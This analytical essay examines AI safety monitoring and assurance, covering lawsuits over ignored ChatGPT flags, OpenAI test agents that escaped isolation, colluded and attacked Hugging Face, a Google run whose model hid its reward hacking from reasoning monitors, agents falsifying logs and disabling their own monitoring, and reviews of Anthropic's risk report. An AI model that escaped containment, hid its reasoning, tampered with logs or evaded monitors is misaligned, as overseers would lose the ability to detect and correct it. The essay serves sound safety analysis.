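The plaintiffs say that people inside OpenAI judged the danger correctly. According to Michigan Public (2026), a complaint filed in April alleges that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities and that the company's leaders chose to deactivate the account instead. Thirty more complaints, filed in September, allege that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the recommendation.

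OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no role.

How to prevent a repeat depends on which side is right. If the plaintiffs are right, the monitor and the first reviewers both worked, and the remedy is to give trained reviewers the authority to act. If OpenAI is right, the reviewers applied a standard that was too strict for this case, and changing who decides wouldn't help much unless the standard changed too.

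OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April for not alerting the police. By then the company had made some changes to its safety policies, according to the Canadian business publication The Logic. OpenAI also said it had strengthened its safeguards and the way ChatGPT responds to signs of distress. But under the referral rule it published that month, a referral still depends on whether a risk is imminent and credible, which is difficult for reviewers to predict from someone's words.

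The legal outcome is undecided. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, as Moon reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Premier David Eby blames the company for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions asking the court in California to dismiss the cases, arguing that any case belongs in British Columbia, Weichel reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026).

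OpenAI also argues that it has no "special duty to warn" of the kind California's Supreme Court established in the 1970s for psychotherapists whose patients seriously threaten an identifiable person. The comparison is imperfect. Therapists know their patients far better than OpenAI knows most of its users, but they don't have automated systems searching every session for signs of violence.

In December, a judge ordered OpenAI to make the shooter's conversations public, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The order doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have warned anyone.

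Canada's federal government has been considering whether to regulate chatbots under its online safety laws. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the case shows the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A legal requirement would leave less of the decision to a company with a reputation to protect. Lawmakers would still have to choose a threshold for reporting, and a company penalized only for missed threats would probably report far too many people.

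### Raine v. OpenAI: hundreds of flags

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%. It also alleges that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. According to Edelson PC, the family's law firm, no meaningful intervention followed.

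If the confidence scores were well calibrated, at least about 21 of the 23 strongest flags were correct. By the complaint's account, then, OpenAI's software reliably detected what the messages were about. The rise over several months should also have been easier to interpret than any single message. OpenAI seems to have had no step for getting a person to help once messages were flagged.

In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk long before he used it. It also said he had broken the company's terms of use, including by getting around protective measures. The family's lawyers reject the idea that a teenager in crisis should bear the blame for how the product responded.

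The two accounts are partly compatible. ChatGPT could have recommended help more than 100 times while OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages, because both can happen without any person finding out. An automatic suggestion to call a crisis line may be enough for many users, but repeating it probably adds little when someone keeps returning in the same state.

Scale makes a stronger response difficult. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had more than 800 million weekly users, so that is over a million people a week. Having a trained person read and respond to every case would require an enormous staff, so a company has to rank them. A sensible ranking should put the alleged pattern in Raine's messages near the top.

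Privacy also limits the possible responses. When the family sued, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. A month later it introduced parental controls that can alert a parent when a teenager appears to be in acute distress. An alert is gentler than a police visit, and a parent is often better placed to help. But alerts work only if a parent has already linked the accounts, and they don't cover adults.

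### Hugging Face: the monitors were running elsewhere

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses, and were looking for ways to cheat. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release accounted for most of the activity.

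At OpenAI's offices, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says that the agents obtained credentials and limited private data from Hugging Face, but that the incident didn't affect OpenAI customers' data.

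Several people and systems had detected parts of the problem before the attack. The dates and decisions below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people or systems noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or see its importance |
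| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, revoked credentials and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
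| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and connected them to Hugging Face the next |

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, after the first three warnings and before the fourth. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had been in its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer, asking whether the breach had affected its data.

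The responders on 27 June had the right facts, including the existence of the message board, but didn't treat them as a reason to stop the agents. On 5 July, OpenAI responded firmly to a compromised piece of software but did not yet understand the broader problem of agents working together outside their limits. Both decisions look worse now than they would have at the time. A security test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so responders had an innocent explanation for almost anything the agents did.

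These warnings came from ordinary security tools, a service failure and employees' own observations. OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' chain of thought, and in March it reported monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Those monitors did not run on the ExploitGym tests. Even a very high coverage figure for one kind of use does not show whether other uses are monitored.

The monitoring gap also covered unusually dangerous tests. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and it let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent has little to gain from honest work on an impossible task, which makes reward hacking more attractive. OpenAI later repeated such tests with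 the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold.

### Would the monitor have stopped it?

OpenAI says that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is plausible, because the agents were often open in their reasoning. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token." There were also 700 attacking agents, so a monitor with only a 1% chance of flagging each one would have had a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one if its errors were independent. The errors would not have been independent, because many of the agents ran on the same model and influenced one another, but the monitor needed to notice only a few of them.

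But the claim concerns the system OpenAI had in late August, not the one it had in early July. During its investigation, the company used what it learned to improve its monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour in this incident. Testing a monitor on a case that helped to shape it gives weak evidence of how it would perform on new cases. A fairer test would run the July version on the July records, or the new version on a different incident that its designers hadn't seen.

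OpenAI's statement also gives no false-alarm rate. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If the monitor had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless agents, the security team would have received dozens of false alerts. That would be manageable over a few days of testing, but a rate of 5% would have produced more than a thousand. METR and Redwood did not check the claim because confirming OpenAI's account was outside the scope of their investigation.

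Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found that they had succeeded, always on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. In its technical report, OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, and that the models were highly explicit about these deceptions in their reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning would therefore have had good evidence this time, but it would be much harder to catch a model that was less candid in its chain of thought.

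The greatest uncertainty is how people would have responded to the page. They had already investigated alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the tests continued or restarted. An additional page might have mattered more if it had quoted an agent describing its plans. But people might also have seen it, like the earlier alerts, as a normal result of security tests.

### New rules for responding

OpenAI's new rules address this weakness. Its monitors now send the most severe alerts to staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects those staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule still depends on a person or a monitor giving the alert the highest severity rating.

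OpenAI aims to issue notifications within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning, so up to an hour could pass before anyone intervenes. In the July attack, Hugging Face's internal data began leaking about three minutes after the agents uploaded a harmful file, too soon for any human to respond. But the agents had been preparing for days, and an alert about the preparation would have left plenty of time to act. OpenAI is developing a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert, and eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

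OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring to require chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For GPT-6 Astra-class models, the requirement covers every internal or external workload that uses tools, although earlier disclosures show some gaps remain in OpenAI's public services. The company also paused reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks to strengthen its security and monitoring, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*.

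OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get past security boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents. The plan also specifies who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. These rules would have helped in May, when a team saw two of the listed behaviours but the information didn't reach the people who needed it. OpenAI is writing the rules in response to that incident, so they fit it closely, but the company acknowledges that future incidents may look different.

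### Deciding what to tell the public

Another incident embarrassed OpenAI in early September, when outside researchers revealed that its agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a reporting framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

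OpenAI had seen the Hugging Face attack as a security incident with an outside victim, and the wiki posts as more like a research finding. It said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had already signed a European Union code of practice with reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The wiki posts may or may not have been serious enough to fall under that code.

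OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. It explains which cases the company will report, how it will investigate them and what each report will contain. OpenAI released it with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, write that the company also introduced a new process for employees to report safety issues internally.

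This is an improvement, because other developers can learn from failures they would otherwise never hear about. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which cases qualify. It also concerns misalignment, so it does not appear to cover cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the main danger came from a user.

### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

The public hears about a flagged account mainly when something terrible follows, so counting cases like these doesn't show that monitoring usually fails. If a reviewer calls the police and they prevent a shooting, the company has good reasons to keep quiet, including the privacy of the person involved. Often the company won't know that it succeeded, because the flagged person might never have attacked anyone anyway.

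Suppose one company identifies 1,000 dangerous users and stops 990 of them, while another identifies 20 and stops 10. The first fails 1% of the time and the second 50%, but a newspaper reader would see ten tragedies in both cases.

Known failures also undercount the total by an unknown amount. The wiki posts became public because outsiders found them. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many similar episodes left no trace on a public website, and OpenAI can count only those its employees or monitors have noticed.

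Even a complete list of incidents from July's tests wouldn't give a rate for ordinary use, because the agents had fewer safeguards and were given many impossible tasks. To estimate that rate, a developer would have to publish how many alerts it received and what it did about them, then investigate a random sample of conversations, including ones no monitor had flagged. The sample would have to be enormous to estimate the rate of very rare harms.

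## Do curation and monitoring together give strong assurance?

Curation and monitoring together stop more harm than either does alone. But one fault can weaken both at once, so a developer can't treat their failures as independent and multiply two moderate failure rates to get a very small one. Such faults have already occurred in practice, and nobody knows how often. Using both safeguards is therefore a good reason to expect less harm, but a much weaker reason to expect almost no harm of the most severe kind.

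### What each layer adds

Training-data filters, good training examples and monitors have different weaknesses, and an attacker has to get past all three. A filter still helps when someone finds a new jailbreak, but it doesn't stop an agent from deleting files. Good training examples make such behaviour less common, and a monitor can catch some of the remaining failures.

Engineers call layered safeguards defence in depth. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend it for AI because nobody understands the inside of a trained model well enough to show that it is free of faults, so the surrounding system has to cope with them. In their design, simpler systems guard the AI, and the last of these is conventional software that engineers can check thoroughly.

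Many monitors for language models don't fit that design, because they are language models too. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor its coding agents, and Anthropic had Claude search its transcripts for security incidents. A language model can judge context far better than a simple program. But it has probably learned from much of the same text as the model it monitors, so it may fail to recognize some of the same problems.

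### How a shared cause changes the numbers

Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses and the monitor misses 10% of failures. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to why the model failed, one use in 100,000 results in a dangerous failure that the monitor doesn't catch.

Now suppose a fifth of the failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor, so it misses all of them. It still catches 90% of the others. The rate of unstopped failures is then 2.8 in 100,000, of which 2 come from the shared cause. In general, it is

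*p* × [*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*]

where *p* is the model's failure rate, *c* is the share of failures with the shared cause, and *m* is the share of other failures that the monitor misses. If the developer builds a monitor ten times better, with *m* at 1%, the rate falls only to 2.1 in 100,000. It can't fall below 2 unless the developer deals with the shared cause.

The table extends the example to several monitors. Each independently misses 10% of ordinary failures, and all miss every failure with the shared cause. The figures are failures that no monitor stops, per 100 million uses.

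| Failures with the shared cause | One monitor | Two monitors | Three monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1% | 1,090 | 199 | 110 |
| 20% | 2,800 | 2,080 | 2,008 |

A 1% share hardly matters with one monitor, but with three it accounts for 100 of the 110 remaining failures and makes the total 11 times what the developer would calculate by assuming independence. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence about shared causes when it relies on more layers.

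Ordinary tests can easily miss the problem. With a 20% share, the single monitor catches only 72% of all failures. A developer who tested it on a random sample of 50 real failures would see about 14 misses instead of five, and would probably notice. But if one use in 10,000 fails, finding 50 failures means examining about 500,000 uses with a method that doesn't have the same blind spot. Developers usually write or generate test cases instead, and most of these are failures that someone already knows how to recognize. The monitor could score 90% on such a test, and multiplying the two rates would seem justified.

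Karne's finding that monitors do better on requests the model would have refused anyway is direct evidence that the errors are related.

### When one fault weakens several safeguards

In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Open discussion of the shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often related terms appeared. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty had worked.

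Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

If the 26% rise reflects the true number of hacks, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Hacks the model did not mention would have risen from 112 to 459, about four times as many, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to 801. Much of the 61% drop would have come from the model writing less about each hack.

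This is a common-cause failure because one mistake affected both training and monitoring. The penalty did not stop the hacking, and it removed evidence that a monitor could have used. A monitor that relied entirely on the model mentioning its hacks could have caught at most 89% of them at the start and 64% at the end.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the process that applied the penalty, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation. But the run was small and not part of any production model, and a monitor that reads actions as well as reasoning could still catch a hack that the model doesn't mention. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

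Other companies have had related problems. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report Anthropic published in August, highlights grading pressure on the models' reasoning and a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources were not monitored. In October 2026, OpenAI agents weakened the company's safety monitoring while doing routine work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI has no satisfying explanation yet.

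The setup around a model can also be at fault. Anthropic found that all four incidents in which its models broke into real systems happened in tests built by the same partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. That one error exposed real systems and made the instructions false, so Claude had a reason to believe that nobody would be harmed. Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, as is standard in such tests, so they couldn't make up for the mistake.

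In the July tests in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards were again off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. These tests don't measure how often such failures occur in ordinary use. They do show that a developer can't treat the model's restraint and its containment as independent if that restraint depends partly on the model believing it is contained.

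Developers use alignment tests to choose training data and to decide how much monitoring a model needs. If the model recognizes that it is being tested, the results can be misleading, and both safeguards can end up too weak. METR (2026) raised this problem, called evaluation awareness, as a concern when reviewing an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6.

### What a safety case has to contain

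A developer who claims that these layers are enough has to explain why, and the standard format for that is a safety case. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems later adopted them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that a case begins with risk management. The developer identifies what could go wrong, assesses the risk, decides how to control and monitor it, and sets the level of risk it will accept. The case then sets out a claim about safety, the evidence, and the argument that connects them. The developer starts the case when design begins and updates it until the system is retired.

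Bloomfield and Rushby add that the claim should include a limit, such as no more than one failure in a million uses.

Suppose a company wants to claim that an agent managing a hospital's records will permanently destroy any of them in no more than one task in 10 million. It might argue as follows:

- Tests show that the agent attempts a harmful deletion once in 10,000 tasks.
- The monitor stops 99% of those attempts.
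- Backups restore the records in 90% of the remaining cases.

Multiplying these figures gives exactly one in 10 million. The claim could still be wrong even if all three are well supported, because the multiplication also assumes that the failures are independent. If a shared cause makes the monitor always miss a fifth of the attempts, the true rate is about one in 480,000, or 21 times the limit. A good safety case would state independence as a separate claim and give evidence for it.

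Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for advanced AI often leave out too much of this work. Researchers tend to write them after development and base them on tests of the finished model that found nothing dangerous. One published framework uses evidence to support the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two. By contrast, an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in tests.

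Google's training accident supports this point. Someone who tested only the resulting model might have been reassured by how rarely its reasoning mentioned hacking. They would have needed records of how Google trained the model to understand why such mentions were rare.

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development. They think Greenblatt's worry is close to what safety engineers call "paper safety", where a document only justifies a decision that someone has already made. A company under pressure to release a model has an incentive to write such a document.

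But better records wouldn't fully solve the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby say that in industries such as aviation, confidence in a system depends on understanding almost completely how it works, which they consider infeasible for current AI. A complete history of training decisions could help developers find mistakes like Google's, but they couldn't learn from it exactly how those decisions shaped the model.

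### Anthropic's argument and METR's review

Anthropic's August 2026 report contains one of the most detailed public arguments of this kind. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model as they stood in mid-July, and Anthropic concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. The argument has eight main claims, including that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely, that many kinds of catastrophic harm are likely to be mitigated, and that Anthropic's list of threats is sufficient.

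The headline claims use terms such as "low" and "somewhat likely" instead of rates. This is honest, since Anthropic doesn't have the evidence for precise figures, but the claims therefore don't provide the kind of limit that Bloomfield and Rushby require.

Much of the argument depends on the first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic means that they probably can't deliberately evade the methods it uses to check them. Finding no evidence of severe misalignment is a good sign if this claim is right, but a much weaker one if it is wrong, and in that case several of the other claims are weaker too.

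For reversible harm within the company, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, that many of them would take place where monitors are running, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that the company would then respond. If there were ten monitored attempts, each with an independent 50% chance of detection, the chance of missing all ten would be about one in 1,000. But if there were also a 5% chance that the model could hide everything it did from the monitors, the chance of missing all ten would be about one in 20.

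Anthropic acknowledges this weakness. Among other limitations, it says that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that their capabilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks.

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought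 Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed passages, but did neither, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions before publication.

Their reason for agreeing matters for future models. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, that reassurance weakens as the model becomes more capable, and the case for safety depends more on the safeguards. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models in summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". A year later, Anthropic raised its rating to low.

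METR reached a similar view of a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research too much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from July's models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning.

### Is strong assurance too much to ask?

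Defenders of current safeguards can point to evidence of improvement. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report which found that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If cheating on small tasks is a warning sign for more serious ones, as the article's headline suggests, then the drop is good news about both. How good depends partly on how the cheating was measured, since Google's model mentioned its hacks less but kept using them.

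Layered safeguards also make misuse harder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has "seen and blocked potential attempts" to misuse its models for bioweapons. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he lists strong biological safeguards among the measures that cost the company commercially. Attackers who have to keep opening new accounts and testing new wordings need more time and skill, and some will give up. A safeguard can therefore be well worth having even if nobody knows exactly how often it fails.

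It would also be odd to demand near-perfect assurance for every use of a language model when we don't demand it for a web browser. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that assurance is normally needed only where the possible harm is so serious that it must be rare. They accept testing for everyday risks, and some failures in new technologies as long as people can recover and learn from them. By that standard, current safeguards are probably good enough for most people who want help with an essay or a spreadsheet.

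The critics' comparison with aviation and nuclear power is much more persuasive for systems that could cause irreversible or widespread harm. Engineers in critical industries must justify their confidence in failure limits, such as aviation's one in a billion, before a system goes into operation. Feakins and colleagues argue that advanced AI already qualifies as a safety-critical system in some settings. Bloomfield and Rushby say that learning from failures isn't acceptable as the main strategy when the first failure could be irreversible.

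The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because language models change faster and some users deliberately search for prompts that make them fail. However, a company can rerun an AI agent's decision thousands of times and withdraw a hosted model within a day, which no aircraft maker can do. These differences affect how developers should gather evidence, but they don't justify accepting more risk of catastrophe.

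The older industries have had disasters too, including Fukushima and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Bloomfield and Rushby note that serious accidents in complex systems often result from unexpected interactions between parts that each work as specified. If layers of protection sometimes fail together even when engineers understand the parts well, an AI developer that lacks this understanding has even less reason to assume that curation and monitoring fail independently.

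The same model can help one customer write emails and another run a power station, so the level of assurance required should depend on the use. Engineers sometimes include software of uncertain quality in critical systems, but they design the rest of the system to stay safe if that software misbehaves.

### What would make the argument stronger?

Developers could strengthen the case for safety by limiting a model's permissions and making its actions reversible, which directly reduce harm. They could also estimate the risk of rare, severe failures, invite outside review and report incidents. These steps mostly improve the evidence, though developers can use what they learn to make systems safer.

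We can compare them using the earlier model, which has 2,800 unstopped failures per 100 million uses, if we assume each failure would cause severe harm.

| Change | Severe harms per 100 million uses |
|---|---|
| None | 2,800 |
| A monitor ten times better on ordinary failures | 2,080 |
| Permissions that block 90% of the harmful actions | 280 |
| Backups that undo 90% of the damage | 280 |
| Tail estimation, outside review or incident reporting | 2,800 at first, but with better evidence |

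Limited permissions help so much because they work regardless of why the model misbehaves. An agent without the password to a database can't delete it, whether the agent has misunderstood an instruction, fallen for an attack or acquired a hidden trait in training. A conventional program can enforce the restriction, and such a program fits Bloomfield and Rushby's design much better than another language model does.

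But limiting an agent's permissions also makes it less useful, and people can set the limits up incorrectly, as happened in the four Anthropic incidents. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, which is a sensible response to what happened there. These limits do little to prevent dangerous advice to a human user, because the model can cause that harm just by writing an answer.

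Making actions reversible gives monitors and people more time to respond. If a hospital's software keeps deleted records for 30 days, an alert an hour after a deletion is soon enough to restore them. The developer can then treat a high-stakes action more like a low-stakes one. But backups don't help with leaks or dangerous advice. If half the severe harms in the example were leaks, backups that undid 90% of the others would leave 1,540 harms, compared with 280 if there were no leaks.

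Tail estimation improves the developer's estimate of how often the model fails in unusual cases. The most useful version would test the model and its safeguards together and estimate how often a failure gets past all of them. A rate much higher than the product of the separate failure rates for the model and each safeguard would suggest that the failures share a cause. Tail estimation would still have difficulty detecting a cause that never appears in the tests.

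Outside reviewers can challenge assumptions that a company has overlooked or has reasons not to question. Preparing for a review can also uncover evidence, as when Anthropic discovered the transcripts behind its fourth security incident while assembling material to share with METR. Reviewers can also disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its own conclusion that the risk was very low.

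How much a review adds depends on access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part, of misalignment risks from agents used inside the companies. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive private data. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason to keep it private, but it means outsiders must take much of METR's judgement on trust.

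In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, comparing them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, but its published disagreements show that it can still be a useful critic. Gyges is right, though, that the comparison with banks is weak, because a bank can't dismiss a government supervisor whose findings it dislikes. Evaluators would provide more assurance if a company couldn't end their access or block their findings.

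Incident reporting is especially useful for finding shared causes that nobody expected. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using near misses as early warnings for systems in which a failure would be unacceptable. If developers investigated 30 near misses and found no shared causes, the rule of three would suggest that such causes account for at most 10% of similar cases. Showing that the share is below 1% would take about 300 near misses with no shared causes.

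That estimate would be too optimistic if all the near misses came from monitors' alerts, because failures that the monitors always miss would be left out. Developers also need cases from other sources, such as employees, customers and random audits. For each case, they should record which safeguards were running and why each failed to stop the problem, so that investigators can tell whether several failed for the same reason.
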